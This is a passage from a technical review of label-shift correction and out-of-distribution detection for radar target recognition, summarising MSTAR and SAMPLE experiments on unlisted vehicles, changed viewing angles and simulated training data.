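EM relies on calibrated probabilities, and temperature scaling may not calibrate them well enough. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, found that scaled networks can still give some classes too much probability on average. They add a constant b for each class, fitted on the same validation data as the temperature T:

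$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}$$

They also replace the counted training frequencies with the network's average calibrated probabilities on validation data, so that EM estimates no change in class frequencies when there is none. They prove that the likelihood is concave, so EM can't stop at a local maximum that isn't the global one, which was a concern in the 2002 paper.

In the most extreme shift tested on CIFAR-10, with 8,000 validation and 8,000 test images, the median squared error of the frequency ratios was 0.0069 after temperature scaling and 0.0002 with the added constants. The best matrix method reached 0.0009. Under a milder shift, using 2,000 validation and 2,000 test images instead of 8,000 of each roughly tripled the error. The public part of SAMPLE has fewer measured chips than even the smaller validation set.

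Gains on naturally unbalanced data can be modest. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Prior Shift Adaptation* (2022) reports accuracy gains of 1.1% on web images and 3.4% on plant species. The estimator in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) consistently outperformed EM on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but it too assumes that each class looks the same in training and in the field.

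### When a class looks different in the field

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains that the measured hit and false-alarm rates stay valid because each class's appearance is assumed not to change. Radar data often violate this assumption. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) describes how MSTAR's extended operating conditions vary the depression angle, the position of movable parts and the version of the vehicle, so a T72's image changes.

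The next table shows what happens in the example if the engineer keeps using the old rates of 90% and 10%. Targets make up 2% of field objects in every row. The camouflage row uses the 30% loss of targets that Novak and colleagues measured in 1993, and the other changes are invented.

| Change in the field | "Target" calls | Estimated share of targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 2.0% |
| Camouflage lowers the hit rate to 63% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
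| New terrain raises false alarms to 12% | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| New terrain lowers false alarms to 8% | 9.6% | below zero |
| 5% of objects are an unlisted vehicle, called "target" 60% of the time | 14.1% | 5.1% |

More field images would not reduce any of these errors. Small changes in clutter cause the largest errors because nearly all of the objects are clutter. Camouflage, damage or a new target variant causes a smaller error, but a dangerous one, because the system lowers its confidence in every target just as targets become harder to see.

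Lipton and colleagues suggest testing the assumption by reweighting the labelled chips with the estimated frequency ratios and comparing their average features with those of the field chips. A difference larger than sampling error means something other than the frequencies has changed. But only 20 of the 1,000 field chips in the example show targets, so the test is much more likely to detect new terrain than newly camouflaged tanks.

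### Label shift with a new class

An unlisted vehicle violates the condition that every class in the field also occurs in training. *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) studies this case, allowing the frequencies of known classes to change and a new class to occur, while each known class looks the same as in training.

The frequencies can't be determined without further assumptions. If a decoy produces exactly the same chips as a T72, a field with 10% T72s looks the same as one with 5% T72s and 5% decoys. Garg and colleagues prove that the frequencies can be recovered if each known class produces some images that no other class, known or new, produces. They can also be recovered if the new class never looks like a known one and no known class's image distribution is a mixture of the others'.

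PULSE estimates each known class's share of the field from images that only that class produces. If 40% of labelled T72 chips score above a confidence that practically no other object reaches, and 2% of field chips score that high, then T72s make up 0.02/0.40 = 5% of the field. PULSE uses these shares only as relative frequencies, because subtracting many slightly wrong shares from 100% would give a poor estimate of the new class's share. It then reweights the labelled data to match these frequencies and trains a second network to separate the reweighted data from field images, which also yields the new class's share.

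On CIFAR-10, counting images of the new class, the uncorrected classifier labeled 67.1% of images correctly and PULSE labeled 86.1% correctly. PULSE's estimate of the new class's share was off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 7.8 points on CIFAR-100. These errors were tolerable because new classes made up between 22% and 64% of the test images across the seven datasets, but errors of this size would hide a vehicle type missing from the training classes if it made up 1% of objects.

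PULSE also has to train on a batch of field images that already contains the new class. An OOD monitor can evaluate the first chip it receives, so PULSE can't replace the monitor on a missile seeker, though it might suit surveillance images that analysts process later.

Garg and colleagues leave changes in the appearance of known classes to future work. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that when known classes change in more than their frequency, the conditions from label shift are not enough to identify the new class. This harder problem arises when a new vehicle appears along with new terrain or camouflage.

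### Missing evidence on radar and infrared images

A short search found no SAR or infrared study that varies how common targets are in the test data and measures how well these corrections work. Older conference papers and military theses may contain one.

The nearest radar work changes the balance of the training data instead. *Energy Score-based Pseudo-Label Filtering and Adaptive Loss* (2024) builds MSTAR training sets in which the most common class has about 10, 20 or 30 times as many chips as the rarest, but it treats the imbalance as a training problem. *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (2021) describes a competition on radar and optical chips of ten vehicle types, with unbalanced training data and equal numbers per class in the test set. *Multi-Modal Domain Fusion for Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification* (2022), which uses the same data,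 reports that sedans made up 80% of the training samples. The correction would multiply a sedan's probability by about 0.13. This label shift is large, but correcting for it raises the probability of rare vehicles, whereas a military system usually has to lower its confidence in them.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on MSTAR by drawing test sets with few targets. If they drew the chips at random from the conditions seen in training, each class would look the same as it did in training, so the corrections should work. A more useful test would change both the share of targets and the depression angle.

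## Radar experiments with vehicle types left out of training

MSTAR has only ten vehicle types, so researchers usually simulate unlisted vehicles by leaving some of the ten out of training. They train the classifier on the remaining types and test it on new chips of all ten. The monitor should accept the known vehicles and reject the omitted ones, which radar engineers often call confusers. *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification* (2017) already included such a test, because the detection stage of a target recognition system can send the classifier vehicles that were not in its training data.

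The result has to include both the share of known vehicles accepted and the share of omitted vehicles rejected, because a monitor can maximize either one alone by accepting or rejecting everything. AUROC measures how well the monitor's score separates known from omitted vehicles across all thresholds.

### Exchanging the known and omitted vehicles

Lee and Kim ran nine versions of this test in their 2024 study. They trained a small convolutional network on five vehicle types: the 2S1 howitzer and four lighter armoured vehicles, the BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70. They left out the D7 bulldozer, the T62 and T72 tanks, the ZIL131 truck and the ZSU23 anti-aircraft gun. The test set had 1,825 chips of known types and 1,677 of omitted ones. Five versions kept these groups and varied the amount of training data from 1,784 chips down to 90. The other four changed which types were known and used a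 quarter of the available training chips.

The table gives the AUROC in percent for the original groups and for the two groups swapped, both with a quarter of the data. The correlation score measures how strongly a new chip's feature vector correlates with those of known chips. The last two columns show the results of applying each score to residuals, a transformation proposed by the study and explained in a later subsection.

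| Score | Original groups | Exchanged | Original groups, residuals | Exchanged, residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 91 | 45 | 87 | 63 |
| Nearest neighbours | 88 | 63 | 85 | 59 |
| Correlation | 81 | 66 | 81 | 62 |
| ViM | 75 | 51 | 77 | 31 |
| OpenMax | 74 | 62 | 83 | 65 |

Every score got worse after the exchange, and none exceeded 66%. Mahalanobis distance fell from the best of the five to slightly worse than guessing, ranking omitted vehicles as more familiar than known ones a little more than half the time. The number of training chips hardly changed (448 before, 473 after), so the choice of vehicles probably explains most of the drop. Lee and Kim report one figure per version, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

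They did not test why the exchange matters so much. A bulldozer, a truck, an anti-aircraft gun and two tanks may differ enough that a network can separate most of them with coarse features. The lighter armoured vehicles may then share those features with the known types. A network trained to separate four similar armoured vehicles has to learn finer distinctions, which may also help it distinguish a bulldozer from them.

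The scoring method can also cause poor detection. When Lee and Kim left only the 2S1, BMP2 and BTR70 out of training, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 46% and nearest neighbours 91%. Both scores use features from the network's last hidden layer, so those features did distinguish the omitted vehicles, but the Gaussian model used by Mahalanobis distance did not capture the difference. This is consistent with the suspicion that radar features, which change with viewing angle, do not form one Gaussian cluster per class. In the exchanged version of the experiment, nearest neighbours also did poorly, so the features probably overlapped.

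### A high AUROC with a useless threshold

A working monitor needs a threshold, and Lee and Kim set theirs without looking at any omitted vehicles, as an engineer in the field would have to. Each known type gets its own threshold, equal to the highest score of any training chip of that type. The monitor rejects a new chip only if it exceeds the thresholds of all known types. With Mahalanobis distance and the original groups, this rule gave the following results:

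| Training chips | AUROC | Known vehicles accepted | Omitted vehicles rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,784 | 93% | 99% | 9% |
| 893 | 92% | 98% | 26% |
| 448 | 91% | 85% | 80% |
| 180 | 85% | 2% | 100% |
| 90 | 80% | 1% | 100% |

With all the training data, the monitor rejected only about 145 of the 1,677 chips of omitted vehicles. With a tenth of the data, it rejected every chip of an omitted vehicle but also nearly every chip of a known one. The AUROC differed by only 8 points between the two cases, so it doesn't reveal either failure.

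The scores themselves would have allowed a much better threshold. Let J be the largest gap, over all thresholds, between the share of known chips accepted and the share of omitted chips accepted. The curve behind the AUROC can then never rise more than J above the diagonal, which limits the area under it:

$$\text{AUROC} \le 1 - \frac{(1-J)^2}{2}$$

An AUROC of 92.9% therefore requires a J of at least 62 percentage points. At the preset threshold, the gap was 7 points.

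Two effects probably explain why the rule's results vary so much. In a large training set, the highest score comes from the most unusual chip, so a single bad image can widen the accepted region for a vehicle type. In a small set, the engineer estimates the class means and the covariance matrix from the same few chips that set the threshold. The fitted Gaussian matches those chips too closely, so new chips of the same vehicle fall outside the accepted region.

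For other scores, the same rule erred in the opposite direction, rejecting too many known vehicles. With all the training data, OpenMax and nearest neighbours each rejected 96% of omitted vehicles but accepted only 62% and 69% of known ones, respectively. Thresholds set on separate calibration chips would control the rejection rate only for known vehicles.

Small training sets also weaken the scores. When Lee and Kim cut the training data from 100% to 5%, the AUROC of the correlation score fell from 92% to 53% and that of nearest neighbours from 95% to 60%. The smallest set had 12 to 35 chips per type, so a force with only a few dozen chips of each listed vehicle could have a monitor that does little better than guessing.

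### Subtracting pairs of feature vectors

Lee and Kim's residual method changes what a score receives as input:

1. Shift and scale each feature vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Subtract the vectors of training chips of one known type from the new chip's vector, entry by entry. Each difference is a residual.
3. Treat the entries of a residual as a sample of numbers, ignoring their positions in the vector, and compute a score from their distribution.
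4. Average the scores for that type and repeat for every other known type. Reject the chip if no type fits.

If v and u are two standardised vectors with correlation ρ, the variance of their residual is

$$\text{Var}(v-u) = 1 + 1 - 2\rho = 2(1-\rho)$$

Two chips of the same vehicle with a correlation of 0.9 give a residual variance of 0.2, while two unrelated chips with a correlation of 0 give a variance of 2. A T72 should therefore produce residuals with low variance when compared with other T72s and high variance when compared with trucks. A vehicle type left out of training should produce high-variance residuals when compared with every known type.

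The formula also shows that the variance of a residual contains no more information than the correlation between the two original vectors. Consistent with this, a score based on both residual variance and correlation stayed within about four percentage points of the score based on correlation alone in all nine versions of the test.

Residuals helped most with scores that are computed by fitting a statistical distribution. They raised the AUROC of OpenMax in all nine versions and that of Mahalanobis distance in six. The largest gain was for Mahalanobis distance, from 46% to 87%, when Lee and Kim left out the 2S1, BMP2 and BTR70. Nearest neighbours reached 91% in that version without residuals, so the transformation mostly compensated for a poor model there.

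Using residuals lowered the AUROC of nearest neighbours in eight of the nine versions. Lee and Kim attribute this to the loss of information about individual features, which the method relies on. The results for ViM were mixed. Its AUROC was 31% in the exchanged version, where it usually ranked omitted vehicles as more familiar than known ones.

The method did not solve the threshold problem either. With all the training data, Mahalanobis distance on residuals rejected 17% of omitted vehicles instead of 9%. The AUROC figures for residuals also depend on a scaling constant that Lee and Kim set by hand. They warn that another value could change the results significantly.

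Computing time is another limit, since 1,784 training chips form about 1.6 million pairs. To save time, Lee and Kim compared each test chip with only a tenth of the training chips. In the smallest training set, that leaves about nine chips for five vehicle types. They think this may explain some of the poor results with little data.

### How OpenMax goes wrong on radar chips

OpenMax moves part of each class's logit to an extra "unknown" class. Giusti, Ghio and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Similarity-Based Openmax Classifier for Open Set Recognition in SAR Images*, traced this calculation on radar chips and found two ways it fails. They trained their network on eight vehicle types, leaving out the 2S1 and the BMP2. The test set had 434 chips of the trained types and 104 of the omitted ones.

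Two of their worked examples show the method doing what it should:

| | Chip accepted as BTR70 | Chip rejected as unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Highest logit | 22.4 (BTR70) | 21.0 (M2) |
| Distance from that class's centre | 5.5 | 20.3 |
| Share of that logit moved to "unknown" | 0 | 0.99 |
| Resulting logit for "unknown" | 14.2 | 39.9 |
| Final output | BTR70, 0.99 | unknown, 0.99 |

Ordinary softmax would have labelled the rejected chip an M2, an American infantry fighting vehicle, with a confidence of 0.99. The chip's highest logit is almost as large as the accepted chip's, so maximum logit would hardly have separated the two. OpenMax rejected the chip because it lay nearly four times as far from the centre of its highest-scoring class as the accepted chip did from its own.

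The accepted chip also shows a weakness in how OpenMax computes the "unknown" logit. The chip lies close to the BTR70 centre, so OpenMax moved none of the BTR70 logit to "unknown", which still received 14.2 from the other seven classes. The chip is far from their centres, as any BTR70 should be, so OpenMax moved most or all of the logits of the highest-ranked ones. If a network gives mostly positive logits, these contributions add up and can exceed the logit of the correct class, and OpenMax rejects a known vehicle. If many logits are strongly negative, they lower the "unknown" logit, and OpenMax accepts a vehicle left out of training.

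An engineer can limit both errors by moving logits only from the few highest-ranked classes. Giusti and colleagues object that choosing how many classes to include requires prior knowledge that the engineer may not have. Their version avoids this choice by weighing how similar a chip is to each class against how similar the classes are to each other. A chip that resembles a BTR70 therefore isn't penalised for being unlike a truck.

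### Where the outliers come from

Another option is to train the classifier on outliers as well. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021) adapted outlier exposure to radar in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, calling their version adversarial outlier exposure. It slightly perturbs each outlier to raise the network's confidence, then trains the network to give the altered image low confidence. This teaches the network to give low confidence to images close to each outlier, not just to the outlier itself.

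On SAMPLE, Inkawhich and colleagues report that the method nearly doubled detection performance over the baseline "in key settings", meaning the ones they singled out. They also report that it worked especially well with purely simulated training data. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls SAMPLE flawed and advises caution.

Earlier work used 59,535 SAR images of ships as outliers, according to *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* (2023). That later study used only 2,491 outliers, but they included ground vehicles that a university team had imaged with its own small radar. Such images resemble the vehicle types left out of training more closely than ship images do, though few teams have their own radar. The resemblance matters because left-out vehicles are the hardest outliers to detect, even after outlier exposure,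 as *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) found on MSTAR.

Sisti and Bennette (2022), in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*, divide methods for rejecting unknown classes into those that need a suitable feature space from the start and those that learn one. They argue that a suitable space is hard to find, so engineers often have to learn one using outlier examples. They compare several ways of obtaining these examples and make recommendations for overhead and SAR imagery.

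*Advancing the Design and Utility of Adversarial Machine Learning Methods* (Inkawhich, 2021) describes a system that collects images from the area where it operates during deployment and uses them to update the classifier. A small number of these images improved detection quickly. This approach could suit repeated surveillance of one region, but it can't help the first time a new vehicle appears.

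Engineers can also generate outliers artificially. In *A Comprehensive Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition in SAR Targets*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) model the data with a multivariate normal distribution, pick improbable points near the boundaries between classes, and add noise to them. They also record which neurons respond to familiar inputs and how much those neurons influence the decision, and adjust the scores using distances to nearest neighbours. They report significantly better results than existing methods on several SAR datasets.

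*Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) instead generates whole new classes during training and gives them soft labels, which divide the probability among several classes. The method, UCfpQ, then scores each chip by its similarity and dissimilarity to the known classes to predict two kinds of failure: a wrong label on a known vehicle and any label on an unknown one. This goal is sensible because Rainey and colleagues found that the share of chips a monitor flags as unfamiliar is a poor guide to the classifier's accuracy. UCfpQ outperformed other methods on two datasets.

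Outside radar, *Out of Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure* (Botschen, 2025) combines generated outliers with the adversarial method. The perturbations lower each outlier's energy-based score, which makes the outlier look more familiar, and training then corrects the score. Botschen reports better detection with no loss of classification accuracy.

Generated outliers require no data collection, but the engineer's model determines where they lie. Points between the T72 and truck clusters may teach a network to reject a vehicle that looks partly like each, but they are less likely to help with a tank whose features fall inside the T72 cluster. A system that beats rival methods on average is also not necessarily safe to use, since Lee and Kim's best score with the original groups became their worst after the exchange.

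Some gains are possible without training on outliers. On challenge problems from SAMPLE+, a related dataset, a Gaussian mixture fitted to the intermediate layers of a SAR network beat its baseline by more than 10 percentage points at rejecting clutter and confusers.

### What an omitted MSTAR vehicle can stand for

Leaving vehicles out of training tests whether a monitor can tell those vehicles from the ones in the training set under matched conditions. This is a good way to find failures, because one split with poor results is enough to refute a claim that a monitor rejects unlisted vehicles in general. But a good result supports only a claim about the split that produced it.

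Lee and Kim tested three of the 252 ways to divide ten vehicle types into five known and five omitted. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* reduces the problem of testing so few splits by drawing seven known types at random for each run. The networks are small enough that researchers could run all 252 splits and publish the worst result alongside the average.

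Even that would cover only ten types. Lee and Kim's 1,677 chips of omitted vehicles show just five types, and chips of one type tend to pass or fail together, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of chips. Suppose a monitor rejected every chip of five omitted types, and those five were a random sample of the unlisted types in the field. A monitor that misses 45% of unlisted types would still have about a 5% chance of this result (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05), so the test can't rule out a miss rate of nearly half at the usual 95% confidence level. Omitted MSTAR types are also not a random sample, since they are vehicles that the US Air Force and DARPA could obtain and image in the 1990s.

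These tests may also overstate how well a monitor separates known vehicles from unlisted ones, because Giusti and colleagues used the same physical vehicle in training and testing for each of their eight known types. An opponent's T72 would be a different tank, perhaps with other equipment or damage. In *Successive Embedding and Classification Loss for Aerial Image Classification*, a baseline network classified 90.5% of chips correctly when it had trained on the same physical vehicle and 84.1% when it had not. A monitor may likewise score a T72 that was not in its training data as less familiar, and so closer to an unlisted vehicle.

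Backgrounds can also distort the comparison. *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation* describes MSTAR images in which the ground around one vehicle type is much brighter than around another. A network scored 97.2% on the original images but 65.3% after the researchers balanced the contrast of the test images. A monitor could use the same cue and reject an omitted vehicle because of the ground around it. To examine this, the study prepared two sets of 1,290 chips of the same five omitted types, one from the raw radar data and one with blurred shadows and part of the background removed.

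How often a rejection is correct also depends on the mix of vehicles. Omitted types made up 48% of Lee and Kim's test chips. In their most balanced Mahalanobis result without residuals, the detector accepted 85% of known vehicles and rejected 80% of omitted ones. At those rates, if only one vehicle in twenty were an omitted type, about 78% of the rejected chips would show known vehicles, and an operator might soon stop paying attention to the rejections.

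Finally, the researchers choose the network, the score and its settings knowing which vehicles they have left out. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey of work on MSTAR, proposes a fixed benchmark whose test labels are not public. Hidden labels would prevent researchers from tuning their methods to the answers, but if the test images still came from MSTAR, they would show only vehicles that researchers have studied for more than two decades.

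## Radar experiments with changed viewing angle or simulated training data

In most tests that include vehicle types omitted from training, the known vehicles look much as they did in the training images. In the field, a monitor has to reject unknown vehicle types but accept known ones seen from a new angle or through a different sensor. It can do both only if an unknown type changes its score more than new conditions do. In experiments that change the viewing angle or replace measured training images with simulated ones, the new conditions often change the score at least as much.

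### A few labelled chips and 100,000 unlabelled ones

In *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), Nathan Inkawhich of the US Air Force Research Laboratory presented a method for a force that has only a few labelled images of each vehicle. He tested it on MSTAR with both new vehicle types and a new viewing angle.

A network first learns general radar features from about 100,000 unlabelled chips drawn from eight public datasets. About 90% of the chips show ships or similar targets, and none shows an MSTAR vehicle. The training algorithm, SimCLR, makes two altered copies of each chip, for example by cropping it or adding noise. It then trains the network to place the two copies close together in feature space and copies of different chips far apart.

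Inkawhich then freezes this network and trains a small classifier on its features, using 1 to 25 labelled chips per vehicle type. The basic version is trained only on those chips. The other adds outlier exposure, using the 100,000 unlabelled chips as outliers, so it needs no extra data. Both use softmax confidence at a temperature of 100 as the familiarity score.

The features transferred well from ships to land vehicles. With 25 chips for each of the ten MSTAR types, the basic classifier labelled 90.6% of test chips correctly, compared with 84.5% for the best network trained from scratch. With one chip per type, its accuracy fell to 28%.

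To test the monitor, Inkawhich randomly chose seven of the ten types as known in each run and treated the other three as unknown. His 250 random draws should cover about 105 of the 120 possible splits, but he reports only averages, not the result for the worst split. He also tested the monitor on handwritten digits, random noise and simulated chips of other vehicles. The table gives the average AUROC in percent.

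| Unknown images | 1 chip per type, basic | 1 chip, outlier exposure | 25 chips per type, basic | 25 chips, outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted MSTAR types | 54 | 56 | 82 | 84 |
| Simulated vehicles on grass | 45 | 88 | 53 | 87 |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 60 | 93 | 68 | 97 |
| Handwritten digits | 15 | 94 | 22 | 96 |
| Random noise | 42 | 98.5 | 21 | 99.5 |

The basic classifier did worst on the images that look least like vehicles. Its AUROC on noise was 21%, which means that it scored noise as more familiar than a real vehicle in 79% of comparisons, and extra labelled chips made this worse. Inkawhich calls this result surprising and leaves its cause to later work. Good results on similar vehicles therefore do not guarantee good results on images that a person would reject at once.

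Outlier exposure almost eliminated errors on digits and noise, but it raised the AUROC for omitted vehicles by only about two points at 25 chips per type, probably because the training outliers were mostly ships. Adding more labelled chips raised that AUROC by 28 points.

### Known vehicles at a steeper angle

Inkawhich next trained classifiers at a depression angle of 17° and tested them at 30°. With four known types and 25 chips of each, the basic classifier still identified 82% of the chips correctly at the new angle, and the version with outlier exposure identified 81%.

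Inkawhich plotted the monitor's familiarity scores for known vehicles at 15°, known vehicles at 30° and omitted vehicles at 15°. Known vehicles at 15° mostly scored higher than omitted ones, but known vehicles at 30° scored about as low as the omitted ones. No threshold would therefore stop most omitted vehicles and still accept most known vehicles at 30°. He concludes that "we *cannot* have it all with this design".

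Many of the rejected labels would have been correct. If the classifier correctly labels 81 of 100 known chips at 30° and the monitor flags 60 of the 100, at least 41 of the flagged chips have the right label, because only 19 labels are wrong.

An AUROC measured at familiar angles hides this problem. If a share m of the known chips comes from a new angle, the overall figure is a weighted average:

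$$\text{AUROC} = (1-m)\,A_{\text{old}} + m\,A_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the monitor separates known vehicles from omitted ones with an AUROC of 84% when the known vehicles are seen at the old angle, but only 50%, which is chance, when they are seen at the new one. If half of the known chips come from the new angle, the overall AUROC is 67%.

The omitted vehicles in this comparison were still viewed at 15°. An aircraft looking down at 30° would see unlisted vehicles at 30° too, and their scores might be even lower, making them easier to reject. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies this situation in photographs, where the same change, such as a change in weather, affects both known and unknown objects. Its monitor keeps one reference point in feature space for each group, updates both as images arrive, and scores new images along the line between them. The paper reports that this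 lowered FPR95 by 40 percentage points on shifted images and by 19 points on clean ones. The method relies on a stream of images that contains both groups, so it suits surveillance better than a missile seeker with one target in view.

### Why accepting new views conflicts with rejecting new vehicles

Viewing a T72 from a steeper angle moves its feature vector in some directions, and replacing the T72 with another tank moves the vector in others. An ideal monitor would ignore movement in the directions linked to angle and react to movement in those linked to vehicle type. However, the training data do not show which directions the vector will move in for an unlisted vehicle.

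Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured how much the choice of feature directions matters for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. They used the unknown images themselves to select the most useful directions, which an engineer in the field can't do. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. For one of the networks, directions selected for one set of unknowns made the monitor worse at detecting others.

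Li and colleagues also trained a simple linear classifier on the features of both known and unknown images, but even this could not clearly separate the hardest unknowns. In those cases the network had never learned the difference, so better weighting of the feature directions would not have been enough. They conclude that a classifier trained only on known classes is unsuited to detecting unknown ones. That may be too strong in practice, since some radar monitors reject particular vehicles omitted from training well. But it explains why success with one vehicle does not guarantee success with another.

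Other tests on photographs found the same conflict. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors rely too heavily on changes in image style, so they tend to reject known objects in a new style. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that all seven detectors it tested rejected correctly classified images significantly more often when conditions changed.

Training a network to detect unknowns can also reduce the classifier's accuracy. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *The Best of Both Worlds* that some leading methods detect new classes better but lose a great deal of accuracy when images contain even slight noise. They propose a training method that they say avoids this loss. Outlier exposure did not have this problem in Inkawhich's radar tests, where it lowered accuracy at 30° by at most one point. The conflict in those tests came from the monitor's scores,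 so it remains even when the classifier stays accurate at a new angle.

### Networks trained on simulated chips

Even when the vehicle and viewing angle are the same, simulated images can differ from measured ones in the ground, the speckle and the small details. Rainey and colleagues trained 50 networks, each from a different random start, on simulated SAMPLE chips with added noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.2 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which makes the vehicles hard for a person to see. Networks trained with the noise labelled 73 to 92% of measured chips correctly, compared with 11 to 26% for networks trained without it.

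The team chose this noise level because it worked best on the measured chips taken at 17°, so measured data influenced the training. Those chips also make up 539 of the 1,345 measured chips in the later test, so the reported accuracy is probably somewhat too high.

Rainey and colleagues then attached a nearest-neighbour monitor, which compared each new chip with 10,000 noisy simulated ones. They closely examined four networks, chosen to span the range from least to most accurate on the measured chips at 17°. The monitors raised many alarms on clean simulated chips, although each network labelled at least 91% of these chips correctly. The comparison set held only noisy chips, which makes these alarms less surprising. Adding clean chips to the set would probably stop most of the alarms without retraining the network, but an engineer can do this only for changes known in advance.

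Flagged labels were wrong more often than accepted ones on measured chips. For these chips, the table shows what would happen if an operator discarded every flagged chip.

| Network | Accuracy on all chips | Accuracy on accepted chips | Wrong labels discarded | Correct labels discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69% | 76% | 194 of 417 | 212 of 928 |
| B | 80% | 85% | 128 of 271 | 280 of 1,074 |
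| C | 81% | 83% | 59 of 254 | 154 of 1,091 |
| D | 87% | 92% | 96 of 172 | 336 of 1,173 |

The monitors caught 1.5 to 1.7 times as many errors as flagging the same number of chips at random would have. Even so, discarding the flagged chips would remove more correct labels than wrong ones with every network, and 3.5 correct labels for each wrong one with the most accurate network. That could be acceptable if an analyst checks the discarded chips, but much less so if nobody does.

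The link between flags and errors also depended on the data. On clean simulated chips, network B correctly classified 92% of flagged chips but 83% of accepted ones, so discarding the flagged chips would have lowered its accuracy.

A set of measured chips at 30° also tested the monitors on a change of viewing angle. They flagged 82 to 96% of these chips, but the accuracy of the four networks ranged from 26 to 81%, and the network with the most alarms was also the most accurate. Across all 50 networks, accuracy on this set ranged from 11 to 96%. The monitors correctly flagged most of the chips as unfamiliar, but the alarms gave little indication of whether a particular network could still classify them. These percentages are uncertain because the set has only 114 chips of two vehicle types.

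### Alarm rates and accuracy across 50 networks

Rainey and colleagues also tested whether networks whose monitors accept more chips tend to be more accurate. For each dataset, they calculated the correlation across the 50 networks between accuracy and the share of chips accepted. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise together in a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relationship.

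| Test chips | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | −0.13 | 0.36 |
| Simulated, clean | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Measured, 14–17° | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Measured, 30° | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Only the correlation on measured chips at familiar angles was statistically significant, and a correlation of 0.36 accounts for just 13% of the variation in accuracy. Rainey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution detection can't replace measuring accuracy.

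That conclusion is sound for this monitor, though the data do not rule out a moderate relationship. With 50 networks, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation on clean simulated chips is about −0.02 to 0.50. The correlations also compare whole networks on the same chips, which helps an engineer choose a network. An operator needs to know which labels are wrong, and comparing flagged with accepted chips addresses that more directly.

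None of the radar sets in this study contains a vehicle outside the classifier's known classes. The only new classes were photographs of household objects and pure noise. The study therefore shows how a monitor responds to known vehicles under new conditions, but not whether it could reject an unknown tank at the same time.

The simulated and measured images in SAMPLE are also unusually similar, because its makers modelled the actual vehicles that were measured. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* calls this a very favourable scenario that is unlikely to occur in operations.

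Camus, Louvigné and colleagues (2024), in *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection*, use vehicle models from the internet without adjusting them to match the measured vehicles, so the position of the turret or external equipment may be wrong. In earlier work, they trained a recogniser entirely on such simulations, and it labelled 75% of measured MSTAR chips correctly. A monitor built on such simulations would probably flag more real vehicles than Rainey and colleagues' monitors did.

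### Should new conditions raise an alarm?

If a score can't separate new conditions from new vehicles, engineers have to decide which of the two matters more. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue that only new classes should count as out of distribution, and that a classifier should handle a different camera or level of image compression. What counts as new depends on the task. A kitchen with a bed in it is odd for a system that classifies rooms, but a system that recognises objects should still label the bed correctly. In their view, wanting the object recogniser to be less sure of the bed amounts to wanting a biased classifier.

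They also offer evidence that robustness and detection can improve together. They trained networks on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tested whether softmax confidence could detect the tenth. When they also trained the networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, accuracy rose from 96.0 to 96.8% and average precision, a measure of detection, from 35 to 40%. (Random guessing would give about 10%.)

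The gain nearly vanished on a harder test, closer to target recognition, in which the networks learned nine types of car and had to detect a tenth. Average precision was 21.5% without the extra task and 21.7% with it. The extra task may suit radar even less, because a network could predict the rotation from the direction of the shadow without learning anything about the vehicle.

Rainey and colleagues reply that such robust classifiers do not exist yet, which is consistent with the radar results. But their absence doesn't show that an alarm for unfamiliar conditions will detect when a classifier fails, and Rainey and colleagues' own experiments suggest that it often won't. A monitor that flags 92% of the clean chips when 91% of the labels are right does little to help a weak classifier.

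*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a better reason to flag some changes in conditions, which is that they can hide the evidence needed for a decision. A label given without that evidence may be right by luck, but nobody should rely on it. The paper deals mainly with medical images, but the same could be true of a radar chip in which trees hide most of a tank. Even a better classifier could not recover the missing evidence, so the classifier should abstain even under an ideal version of Ahmed and Courville's approach.

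*TrustLoRA* (2025) defines the task by the result instead. The monitor should reject every wrong label and accept every correct one, whatever kind of shift caused the error. The three definitions require different responses from an ideal monitor:

| Object in view | Flag new classes only | Flag anything unfamiliar | Flag wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
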